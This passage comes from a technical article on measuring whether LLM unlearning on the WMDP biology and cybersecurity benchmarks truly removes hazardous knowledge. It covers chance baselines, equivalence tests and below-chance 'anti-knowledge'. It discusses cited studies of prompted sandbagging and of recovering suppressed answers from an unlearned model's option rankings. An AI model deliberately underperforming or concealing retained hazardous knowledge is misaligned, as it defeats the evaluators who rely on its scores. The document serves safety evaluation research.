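| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42 | 24.44 | 42.73 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00 | 26.12 | 39.45 |

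On the robust questions, the circuit-breaking models score lower than the filtered ones, even though they learned all the hazardous material in training and the filtered models learned little or none of it. A lack of knowledge cannot explain why a model scores lower than one that never had the knowledge, so a lower score does not always mean that more has been forgotten.

The last row helps explain it. The strong-filter model had little hazardous knowledge left, yet adding circuit breaking lowered its robust score from 35% to exactly 25%, a perfect success by the usual criterion. Its cloze score hardly changed, but it lost almost four points on MMLU and about eight on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Some of the ten-point fall on the robust questions may come from removing leftover knowledge, but most of it looks like damage to the model's ability to handle questions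 on this subject.

An open-book test supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. The circuit-breaking models still did badly even with the abstract.

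O'Brien and colleagues count this in favour of circuit breaking, and it may make a model safer, since a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it does not know. But a model can fail to use a passage and still have the knowledge in it. Circuit breaking is also much less durable than filtering under further training.

In the original RMU results, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about 31% on the full biology test after unlearning, roughly nine points below the filtered models. Judging by their MMLU scores, both are also stronger general models, so they should have been better at ruling out weak options. The comparison is rough because the models and test set-ups differ, but it suggests that RMU had already pushed both models below the score expected of a model without the knowledge, and that a further fall to 25% would not have meant more forgetting.

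Easley and Farquhar point out that anyone can bring a model's accuracy down to chance by scrambling the model entirely. Some unlearning methods partly scramble it. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the NPO model often answered WMDP questions with gibberish, which they take as a sign of excessive unlearning, although they still call NPO robust on this test.

### The baseline for cybersecurity

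The filtered models cover only biology. For cybersecurity the evidence is more scattered, and it begins with the same problem of guessable questions.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, unlearned cybersecurity facts and then briefly trained the model on other facts from the same field. Accuracy recovered on some test questions but not others. When they asked a language model what set the recovered questions apart, it answered that the correct option was often the most detailed and specific. They then checked the lengths and found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other 7.

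Those percentages represent 11 questions and 1 question, so the difference could be luck, and the authors looked for a pattern only after seeing the results. But the explanation is plausible. A question's wording can also give away its answer. For example, a test might ask what the "max-temp" setting on a bread machine does and offer only one option that mentions a maximum temperature. If Sondej and Yang are right, some of the accuracy an unlearned model regains when it is retrained comes from better guessing.

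Their question set was more carefully chosen than most. They left out duplicates, questions that test skills, and questions whose correct answer was 60 characters or longer. They also dropped questions that the original model answered worse than chance, since unlearning cannot remove knowledge the model never had. That last step keeps questions the model can answer by guessing as well as those it can answer from knowledge.

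Some of the cybersecurity questions are harmless, and a model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer them. Easley and Farquhar had people rate a sample of 128 questions, and they judged 20 of them to be ordinary computing, such as how to change a file's permissions. Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on the cybersecurity test before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

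$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

The harmless questions are mostly basic, so the model probably gets more than 58% of them right. If it got them all right, its overall score would be 37%. Easley and Farquhar therefore treat 30% to 37% as the ideal range. A model that scored 25% would have lost some harmless knowledge or some ability to answer.

Their method, LIRA, trains a model to process a hazardous request as though it were harmless, and it ended at 37%. This match with the top of the range is unsurprising, because they had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%. RMU lowered accuracy slightly more, but the RMU model's outputs often contained strings of nonsense, so a score in the right range does not prove that the knowledge was removed cleanly.

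The calculation depends on one team's view of what counts as dangerous. It also leaves out the shortcuts, because it assumes that a model without the knowledge would score exactly 25% on the dangerous questions. If shortcuts are as common in those questions as in biology, the real baseline is higher than 30% to 37%.

The baseline also depends on what the developer set out to remove. SHRED, an unlearning method, lowers the probability of the most informative words in each forget-set document, so it can only remove facts that those documents contain. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points, and checked whether the forget set covers the test. For each question, they searched the forget set for words of seven or more letters from the correct answer, excluding very common ones. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the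 biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

A document can share a word with a question without teaching anything relevant to it, as a document on pottery might match a question about bread ovens because both mention temperature. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and found that only one document taught anything relevant to its question. From this they estimate that the forget set teaches material relevant to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. However, one-fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, and five examples are too few to support a precise figure. The search also misses facts that the documents word differently and answers made up of short words, so 46.1% is not a firm upper limit. The biology figure is even less informative, because a collection of more than 24,000 papers will contain almost any long biological word. The forget set includes the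 test questions' source papers, which is better evidence of overlap in biology.

Even so, the estimate shows how far the baseline could move. Zephyr-7B originally scored 44% on cybersecurity. If its accuracy fell to 25% on 10% to 15% of the questions and stayed the same on the rest, it would still score 41% or 42%. That would be the right baseline for the claim that a model has forgotten a particular set of documents. But someone who wants the model to be useless for cyberattacks has no reason to accept it, because a dangerous fact is just as dangerous if the model learned it from another source. Hu and colleagues conclude that the cybersecurity test measures ability in the field rather than memory of the forget set, and that a very low score can come from real removal or from wider damage to the model.

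### Choosing a baseline

A developer should first decide which knowledge the model should lack, and then look for a model that lacks it. Such models exist in biology. The weights of the unfiltered model and its filtered counterparts are public, so a developer can apply a new unlearning method to the unfiltered model and aim for the filtered models' scores on the same questions, with the same scoring rule. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face also includes the shortcut labels and the cloze questions, so reporting each group separately takes little extra work. An open-book test can help show whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or from damage to the model.

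These baselines do not carry over exactly to other models. A stronger model is likely to infer more from the question and the options, so its ignorance baseline should be above 40% on the full biology test. Its score with the question hidden gives a rough estimate of how far above, but the estimate is probably too high because the model can also use its hazardous knowledge when it sees only the options. For cybersecurity, a developer can rate a sample of questions as Easley and Farquhar did, preferably with raters who have no stake in the result.

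There is also a good case for keeping plain 25%, because anyone can calculate it and it is the same for every model and laboratory. Gu and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues both run WMDP through the same public testing software, so a reader can compare their results without working out two baselines. An ignorance baseline is an estimate, and a developer could choose a generous one. A model that scored 48% on the biology test would pass against the 49% calculated above, even though the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model, with all its hazardous knowledge, scores only 53%. When leftover knowledge could contribute to a weapon, a standard that is too strict may be better than one that is too lenient.

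A target as strict as 25% rewards damage to the model. Gu and colleagues treat lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning, on the grounds that the model is less able to recall the knowledge. That reasoning holds only until the score reaches the ignorance baseline, because below that point the model has no more of the knowledge to lose. It therefore makes sense to print 25% beside every result as a common reference, but to stop training at the ignorance baseline. On the cloze questions, the filtered models score about 25%, so that number can serve as both the reference and the stopping point.

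## Testing whether a score is at chance

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses a target of accuracy close to 25%, which doesn't specify how close a score must be. A model that guesses on every question will rarely score exactly 25%, so a tester needs to know how far luck alone can move the score.

### How far luck can move a score

On a test of *n* four-option questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a guesser's score and 25%, is

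$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of 25%.

| Test | Questions | Standard error (points) | Range for 95% of guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 1.21 | 22.6–27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 0.97 | 23.1–26.9% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 2.14 | 20.8–29.2% |
| Biology, robust questions only | 868 | 1.47 | 22.1–27.9% |

Under letter scoring, a model gives the same answers every time rather than guessing at random. The formula still works if the right answers are in random positions, because a model without the knowledge can match them only by luck. If a model without the knowledge would score above 25%, as on the full biology test, that score should replace 0.25 in the formula.

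For example, Feng and colleagues report that an RMU model tested by Łucki and colleagues scored 29.9% on the biology questions, down from 64.4% before unlearning. That is 4.9 points, or about four standard errors, above the 25% expected from guessing. A guesser would score that high less than once in 20,000 tests, though many papers would call the result near random.

A tester can convert the excess into a number of questions. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so

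$$k = \frac{0.299 - 0.25}{0.75} \approx 6.5\%$$

This is the equivalent of fully knowing 83 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 669 before unlearning.

The figure of 83 questions is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score, calculated from the score rather than from 25%. Here that gives a 95% interval of 27.4% to 32.4%, which puts the 83 between 40 and 126 questions. The true interval may be wider, because some WMDP biology questions may come from the same research paper. Miller found that when a test contains groups of related questions, the correct standard error can be three times the simple one. Related questions don't widen the range for guessers, because each guess is independent.

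The model might lean slightly towards the right answer on several hundred questions rather than know 83 of them outright. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, asked an ordinary small model, gemma-2b-it, each biology question with its options in all 24 possible orders. The model's basic score was 44.0%, which the formula converts to 322 known questions, but it got only 172 right in every order.

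The standard error also leaves out differences between training runs and test set-ups. An RMU model in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) scored 28.0% on biology and 28.6% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues' original RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored about three points higher on biology and slightly lower on cybersecurity. All four scores are above the range that contains 95% of guessers' scores.

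### Showing that a score is at chance

Suppose another model scores 27% on the biology questions. This is within the range for guessers, so the tester cannot rule out that the model is guessing. But 27% is also the expected score for a model that knows 34 of the answers and guesses the rest.

If failing to reject chance counts as success, a model that still has some of the knowledge is also more likely to pass on a smaller test. On 20 questions, 95% of guessers score between about 6% and 44%, so a model that scored 40% would pass. Singh (2026) makes the same objection in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, because a small enough test cannot detect any difference.

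An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming success. The tester first declares a margin *m*, the largest departure from 25% that they would tolerate. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true score of 25% + *m* or more, and the other to rule out 25% − *m* or less. The model passes only if both succeed. In practice, this means that the 90% interval around the observed score *s* must lie entirely within the margin:

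$$|s - 0.25| + 1.645 \times SE < m$$

With 1,273 questions and a margin of 3 points, the second term is 2.0 points. That leaves 1.0 point on either side of 25%, so a model must score between about 24% and 26% to pass. The 27% model fails, which means only that the test is inconclusive. The passing range is 23.6% to 26.4% for the 1,987 cybersecurity questions and 24.4% to 25.6% for the 868 robust biology questions. The chemistry test has only 408 questions, too few for any score to pass with a 3-point margin.

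Even a true guesser would fail this test about four times in ten on the full biology set. For a guesser to pass 80% of the time, the set would need about 1,800 questions. Singh's planning formula gives about 1,290, but it accounts for misses in only one direction, though a guesser's score can land too far above or below 25%.

The result depends on the margin, which the tester has to justify. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences of interest are 30 points or more. Both papers sensibly report results for other margins as a check.

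The natural way to judge a margin for WMDP is by how much knowledge it would let a model keep. A true score 3 points above chance is equivalent to knowing the answers to 51 of the biology questions, and one 5 points above to knowing 85. Any observed score from 22% to 28% would pass with a 5-point margin, but almost no score would pass with a 2-point margin.

The tester must also choose the margin before seeing the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin calculated from the data can only show which effects are ruled out. For the 29.9% model, the data rule out a true score more than about 7 points above chance. This bound is worth reporting, but it does not show that the model is equivalent to a guesser. Testers seem to rarely declare a margin in advance. Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence for compressed models and found no margin declared in advance for any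 of them.

### The 35% threshold

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) count a group of questions as forgotten if accuracy on it is no higher than 35%. Their method divides the questions into random groups, called folds, and unlearns them in stages. The first stage removes fold A while keeping the others, the next removes A and B, and so on.

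The 35% bound is based on their smallest folds. They split 735 questions into up to four folds, so the smallest had about 184 questions and a standard error of 3.2 points. Three standard errors above 25% is 34.6%, which they rounded up. They acknowledge that larger folds would justify a tighter bound, but they kept 35% throughout because they found that the choice made little difference to their results.

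This is again a failure to reject chance, with a generous cut-off. On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, 35% is more than eight standard errors above chance, and is about what a model would score if it knew 170 answers and guessed the rest. A cut-off three standard errors above chance would be 28.6%, which the 29.9% model would fail. A threshold of 35% could still be defended on the grounds that even models without the knowledge score about 40% on that test, but Qian and colleagues make a different argument.

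### What an average can hide

Even a score of exactly 25%, on a test of any size, can hide knowledge. Imagine a model that knows 10% of the answers, avoids the right answer on another 30% of the questions, and guesses on the remaining 60%:

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.25$$

On the biology test, this model would reliably answer 127 questions correctly and still have the same expected score as random guessing. Compared with guessing, each of those questions adds 0.75 of a question to the expected score, and each question where the model avoids the correct answer subtracts 0.25, so it takes three avoided answers to cancel one reliably correct answer. A larger test would only measure the 25% accuracy more precisely.

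In Qian and colleagues' results, scores above and below chance cancel out in the average. After layered unlearning with RMU, a model scored 15%, 24% and 33% on three folds of 245 questions each. The average is 24%, within one standard error of chance for 735 questions. But the standard error for each fold is 2.8 points, so the first score is 3.6 standard errors below chance and the last is 2.9 above. Guessing would almost never produce such a spread. The likely cause is that the method unlearns the first fold at every stage and the last fold only once.

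A model can also score near 25% while ignoring the options. If it always answers "C", its score is the share of right answers that are C. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the right answers in MMLU are 22.9% A, 24.7% B, 25.5% C and 26.9% D. In the social science questions, 31.1% are D, so a model that always chose D would score above 25% without using any knowledge. *ViSTA* (2026) reports a score for always choosing the same letter alongside the 25% for guessing, and this score ranges from 21.0% to 30.5% across its categories of 200 questions. Anyone testing on WMDP would do well to count the right answers for each letter in their own copy, because the maintainers corrected the cybersecurity file in March 2024 after a fault in how they had randomised the options, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms.

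Unlearning can make a model favor one answer letter. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 25% of questions before RMU and 62% afterwards.

A strong preference for one letter can hide complete knowledge. For example, a model might give A a probability of 0.70 wherever the right answer is, but always add 0.06 to the letter of the right answer.

| Position of the right answer | Probability of A | Probability of the right answer | Probability of each other letter |
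|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| B, C or D | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Letter scoring picks A every time, so the model scores 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across the four letters. Yet anyone who can see the model's probabilities could work out every correct answer.

### Looking beneath the average

Rotating the options reveals a letter preference. The tester asks each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that each option appears once under each letter. Zheng and colleagues average an option's probability over the four versions, which largely cancels the preference. In the example above, the right answer averages 0.295 and each wrong one 0.235, so choosing the option with the highest average gives the right answer to every question.

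Rotating the options also lets evaluators compare accuracy by position. This is more reliable than counting how often a model picks each letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes that an uneven answer key can skew those counts even when the model has no bias. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) instructed Llama-3-8B to do badly on ten-option questions, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The model was mostly choosing by position, which the overall score did not show. It had not undergone unlearning, but the same check works for models that have.

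The rotated results for individual questions can distinguish models with the same average. The table gives the expected results for 1,273 questions with an even answer key.

| How the model answers | Average score | Questions right in all four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same letter | 25% | 0 |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 5 |
| Knows 10%, avoids the right answer on 30%, guesses afresh on the rest | 25% | 130 |
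| Picks the same option in every order, with no idea which is right | 25% | 318 |

The last row shows that consistently right answers don't prove knowledge. A tester can learn more by retesting the questions that the original model got right in every order. If the knowledge is gone and the wording doesn't hint at the answers, the unlearned model should get only about a quarter of them right. Farrell and colleagues restrict their test to such questions and expect a perfectly unlearned model to answer each one correctly in at most 6 of the 24 orders. A model that always answers "A" would also get exactly 6, so the letter check is still necessary. The score is also less precise on this smaller set. With 172 questions, 95% of guessers score between 18.5% and 31.5%.

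Papers should therefore publish the result for every question. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Question-level results also allow a more precise comparison with a reference model, such as one trained on filtered data, because a tester can compare the models question by question instead of treating their scores as unrelated.

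Results by topic can reveal knowledge that survives in one area. The biology questions range from the history of bioweapons to research on viral vectors, and a high score on one topic could cancel a low score on another in the overall score. However, 95% of guessers on a topic with 100 questions score between 16.5% and 33.5%. With five topics, a guesser has about a 23% chance of falling outside the 95% range on at least one, so a single odd result isn't enough to draw a conclusion without testing more questions on that topic.

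Repeating a test helps only if something changes between runs, and letter scoring gives the same answers each time for the same model and prompt. If the model writes its answers with some randomness, Miller recommends asking each question several times, averaging the results for each question, and calculating the standard error from those averages. This avoids treating four answers to each of 1,273 questions as answers to 5,092 independent questions. To learn whether an unlearning method reliably reaches chance, a developer has to repeat the unlearning itself with different random seeds and report every run, since the run closest to 25% may have got there by luck.

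## What a score below chance reveals

Random guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 15% on the 1,273 biology questions. If a model scores that low, lack of knowledge does not explain the result, and the tester has to look for another cause.

### Why avoiding the right answer takes information

Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual test, in which examinees choose between one right and one wrong answer to each question and are told to guess if unsure. Someone with real memory loss gets about half the answers right, while someone who recognises the right answers and avoids them gets far fewer.

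Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that makes the point exact. One of their examples asks whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Unlearning has fully removed it only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation in training, had the right answer been 1949. Write *Y* for the answer, θ for the original weights and *U* for the unlearning process. Removal then requires

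$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells us about another. A model that reliably avoids 1948 fails this condition, because with a different founding date it would avoid 1949 instead. This is anti-knowledge, a systematic avoidance of the correct answer that itself carries information about that answer.

A score far below chance shows that a model has some relevant information, but not that it could answer the questions, because avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than finding it. Suppose a question asks whether yeast gives off oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen or helium. Someone who knows only that it isn't helium can answer "helium" every time and never be right. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested small models on questions with ten options, where chance is 10%. Qwen-2.5-7B normally got 33.8% of the physics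 questions right. When the prompt told it to pick the option it believed least likely to be correct, it got 3.0%, which means it avoided the right answer on 97% of the questions.

A score at chance does not rule out hidden knowledge either. When Cacioli told three models to underperform deliberately, none scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. Two mostly ignored the instruction, and the third favoured certain answer positions. According to Orthey and colleagues, about 40% of people who fake a deficit avoid the right answers, but 45% to 50% mix right and wrong answers to score at chance, and the standard test misses them. The unlearning method in *ICCU* (2026), which works through rules in the prompt, does this mixing automatically. When a question matches a rule, the method picks a letter from A to D at random, so the expected score on those questions is 25%, whatever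 the model knows.

### Turning a low score into right answers

The simplest way to use anti-knowledge is to discard the model's first choice and guess among the other three options. Let *a* be the model's accuracy. Its first choice is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the questions, and on those a guess among the remaining three is right one time in three. The expected accuracy of the discard rule is therefore

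$$\frac{1-a}{3}$$

| Accuracy of the first choice (%) | Accuracy after discarding it (%) | Equivalent share of answers known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 27.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

The values in the last column assume that the model knows some answers and guesses the rest. The discard rule scores above 25% whenever the true score is below 25%, but only by a third of the shortfall. For example, a true score of 10% becomes 30%.

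The discard rule recovers even less accuracy when there are more options. On ten-option economics questions, Cacioli's "least likely" instruction lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%. Discarding the model's choice and guessing among the other nine options would give 10.8%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, even though the model answered more than half the questions correctly without the instruction. A poor result from the discard rule is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

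The full ranking of the options can reveal much more. The letter probabilities rank all four options, and if the right answer ranks last on 60% of the questions, someone who always picks the last-ranked option scores 60%.

Two models that both score 0% on a four-option test can reveal very different amounts about the right answers. If a model ranks the right answer second, third and fourth in probability equally often, always picking the option at the same rank scores at most 33.3%. If a model always ranks the right answer last, picking the last-ranked option gets every question right. Anyone who can see the letter probabilities and has a few known answers to spot the pattern can get as much from this second model as from one that scores 100%.

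### Low scores without avoidance

Several other faults can push a score below 25%, and each has its own check.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The tester counts refusals as wrong | Score the four letters only |
| The tester counts invalid replies as wrong | Compare the score with the lower chance level for that rule |
| The model favours a letter that is seldom right | Rotate the options |
| The model or the scoring rule disfavours long options | Score the questions whose right answer is the longest option separately |
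| Luck | Test on new questions |

Refusals can lower the score to zero. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. As a control, they told an ordinary model to answer every question about certain people with "I don't know". It scored 0%, which a tester might mistake for perfect avoidance of the correct answers. When forced to choose one of the options, it scored 43.3%. Invalid replies also explain the 14.3% that Jang and colleagues measured for RMU.

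A fixed preference for one letter lowers the score by only a few points on a test with a balanced answer key. Rotating the options, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does, cancels this effect.

On yes-no questions, though, a preference for one answer can distort the score. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) studied WHP+, which tries to obscure facts about a person by training the model on passages about other people with that person's name put in. When asked whether statements about the person were true, the retrained model scored 100% on questions whose answer was yes and 0% on questions whose answer was no. The original model had scored 69.6% and 52.3% on two groups of questions whose answer was no.

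The WHP+ model answered yes to anything that mentioned the target's name. Constant yes answers contain no information about which statements are true, even if they score 0% on a test where guessing would score 50%, because that score only means every correct answer was no. Across training settings, models that revealed fewer of the facts in open questions also answered yes more often, with a correlation of 0.84. A tester who uses yes-no questions should therefore include equal numbers with each correct answer and report accuracy on both groups.

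A model can score well below chance on the biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model that never chose it and guessed among the other three would score (1 − 0.46)/3 = 18%, far below the range for guessers. Text scoring without a length correction favours short answers, so it alone could produce such a result. The low score would still carry information about the right answers, but that information would come from the test writers' tendency to make right answers longer.

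### Aiming for ignorance instead of the lowest score

Chen and colleagues want the model's ranking of the answers to give no usable signal, so they reject driving the right answer to the lowest rank, which they call "reversible anti-knowledge". Their training has three parts. One lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer, another trains the model to respond that it does not know, and the third preserves other knowledge.

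The test used invented people with photographs and biographies. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 61.7% of 120 four-option questions correctly when it could refuse, and 64.2% under forced choice. After unlearning, it scored 5.0% when it could refuse and 15.83% under forced choice. Refusals account for the difference between these last two scores, so only the forced-choice score is relevant to anti-knowledge. The table shows where the correct answer ranked under forced choice.

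| Rank of the right answer | Before unlearning (%) | After unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64.17 | 15.83 |
| Second | 25.83 | 30.00 |
| Third | 9.17 | 30.00 |
| Fourth | 0.83 | 24.17 |

The last-rank rule scores 24.17% on the unlearned model, no better than guessing. The best rule that always picks the same rank scores 30.0%, but an attacker would have to choose it after seeing the results, and random rankings would produce a best rule at least that good nearly half the time (p = 0.473). The discard rule scores 28.07%. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of these strategies detectably beats 25%.

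The discard result is less reassuring than it looks, because the rule's expected accuracy depends only on how often the first choice is right. The rule's 28.07% is above chance because the first-choice accuracy, 15.83%, is below it. On 120 questions, 15.83% is 2.3 standard errors below chance, and a guesser would score that low only about 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues' test of all four ranks together gives a higher p-value, 0.091, but it is less sensitive to a shortfall in one rank.

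When the options were rotated so that each appeared once under each letter, the model's accuracy was 27.7%, slightly above chance. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from the order of the options rather than from the model avoiding the right answers.

A set of 120 questions is too small to reliably detect the gain from guessing by the discard rule. That gain would be about 3 points, and a test would need about 1,270 questions, roughly the size of the WMDP biology set, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a model scores low on 120 questions and no exploit is detected, the test may have been too small to detect one.

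Another result in the same paper is better evidence that the model kept some knowledge. On a separate set of reworded questions with altered images of the same people, the model scored 40.0%, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. Rewording the original questions did not restore its accuracy, so the altered images probably did. Much of the suppression seems to depend on particular pictures.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the part of their method that preserves other knowledge. Its forced-choice accuracy was 8.33%, about half that of the full method. Because they count lower accuracy as better unlearning, this version scored better, but it also refused every question about the people it was supposed to remember.

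Sun and colleagues' method, DF-MCQ, aims for ignorance more directly by training the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. On five-option questions about the people to be forgotten, the model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and its probabilities were almost perfectly even. With WHP+, accuracy was still 36.7%. The DF-MCQ loss is lowest when all options are equally likely, so it doesn't reward making the right answer less likely than the others.

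DF-MCQ has the disadvantage of training on the same kind of question that the test uses. Equal probabilities across the answer choices may partly reflect a learned response to such questions about certain people, rather than forgotten facts. Accuracy also fell from 76.7% to 63.2% on related questions that the model should still have been able to answer.

### How gradient ascent and NPO overshoot

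Older and more common methods have no such stopping point. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Where training raises the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) that the model gives to a text *y* after a prompt *x*, gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A logarithm can fall without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this loss has no minimum. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out that gradient ascent may at first bring a model closer to one retrained without the forget set, but eventually carries it far away. They introduced NPO to slow this down. Its loss compares the model with the original one, π<sub>ref</sub>:

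$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The constant β controls how quickly the pressure to lower the probability of the forget-set text eases. The loss reaches its lower bound only when that probability is zero. The formula doesn't include the probability that a model without the hazardous knowledge would assign to the text.

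The size of the overshoot is easiest to see in nats, the units of a natural logarithm. Each nat that a log-probability falls divides the probability by about 2.7. If *r* is the ratio of the new probability to the original one, NPO's push on a text, relative to its strength at the start, is

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability near 1, and a model without the relevant knowledge would give it a log-probability of −9 nats, or about 1 in 8,000. With β at 0.1, a common setting, NPO still lowers the answer's log-probability with 58% of its initial strength at −9 nats, and with 7% at −33 nats. Only the retain loss or ending training early keeps NPO from pushing the answer well below −9 nats.

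Lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer also makes most alternatives less likely and the most likely one even more so. A model trained for too long would then tend to give the same wrong answer each time, whereas an ignorant model would spread its answers across the options.

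How much this affects a WMDP score depends on the training text. The forget set for biology consists of research papers, so NPO lowers the probability of their sentences and affects the letters A to D only indirectly. That may be why all the WMDP scores Li, Wang and colleagues report after unlearning are above 25%. A method that trains on questions and their answers, such as Chen and colleagues', affects the tested answer directly.

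RMU does not use the correct answers, so it should not teach a model to avoid them. The 15% accuracy that Qian and colleagues found in one fold after layered unlearning with RMU is therefore puzzling. Rotating the answer options would be the first thing to try.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the answer

A multiple-choice score shows only whether the model ranked the right option first. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer, using models whose knowledge he had controlled from the start. He invented 156 people, gave each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, and trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, on 108 of them. He then tried to make the models forget 48 of those 108.

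Some versions had learned the facts and kept them. Others had never seen the 48 people. A third group had learned the facts and then undergone NPO with their lower layers frozen, so only the upper layers could change. These suppressed models must still contain the facts, because their frozen layers work exactly as before.

Kaleem compared the models using the AUROC, which is the probability that one forgotten person's score from the model under test is higher than another's from the never-taught model, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the models, and values near 0 or 1 mean that they separate them well.

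The log-probability the models assigned to the correct city distinguished suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, but the accuracy of their answers did not. The AUROC for accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.58, even with reworded questions.

| Model | GPT-2 Small (nats) | Qwen3-0.6B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught | −9.0 | −11.4 |
| Suppressed by design | −28 and −46 | About −70 |
| Unlearned with NPO | −33 and −36 | −35 to −58 |
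| Unlearned with RMU | No usable model | −19 |

The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for all the suppressed and unlearned models, meaning that they gave the right city a higher probability than the never-taught model did in only 10% to 17% of comparisons. Even for RMU, which had the smallest gap, the right city's probability was more than 2,000 times lower than in the never-taught model. This measure requires output probabilities and a matching model that never learned the facts, but not access to a model's weights.

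General damage accounts for part of the gap. Kaleem also tested the models on 48 invented people whom no model had learned about. NPO lowered the log-probability of their birthplaces by 10 to 17 nats. For the forgotten people, the drop was larger by 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. RMU did little general damage, and nearly all of its gap was specific to the forgotten people.

Even a gap that appears only for the forgotten people may not be specific to the right answer. Kaleem reports the probability of the correct city, which would also fall if the model had become unlikely to name any city after those people's names. The near-chance accuracy fits this possibility, since a model that ranked the right city below the other 11 would almost never choose it. To establish anti-knowledge, a tester would have to compare the probabilities of the right and wrong cities for the same person.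 Without that comparison, the result shows that unlearning pushed these models well past the never-taught state, but not that an attacker could use the gap to identify the answer.

Kaleem's other measures gave conflicting results on some models. Linear probes and relearning, which trains a model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns, both distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones. On the Qwen3 model unlearned with RMU, however, the probes found almost nothing (AUROC 0.54 at three-quarters of the model's depth), while relearning was much faster than in a never-taught model (0.82). The gap was smaller with NPO, at 0.54 for the probes and 0.58 to 0.61 for relearning. Linear probes may also be too weak to detect the knowledge that remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used generative probes and found that information survived in the internal states of unlearned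 models on three benchmarks.

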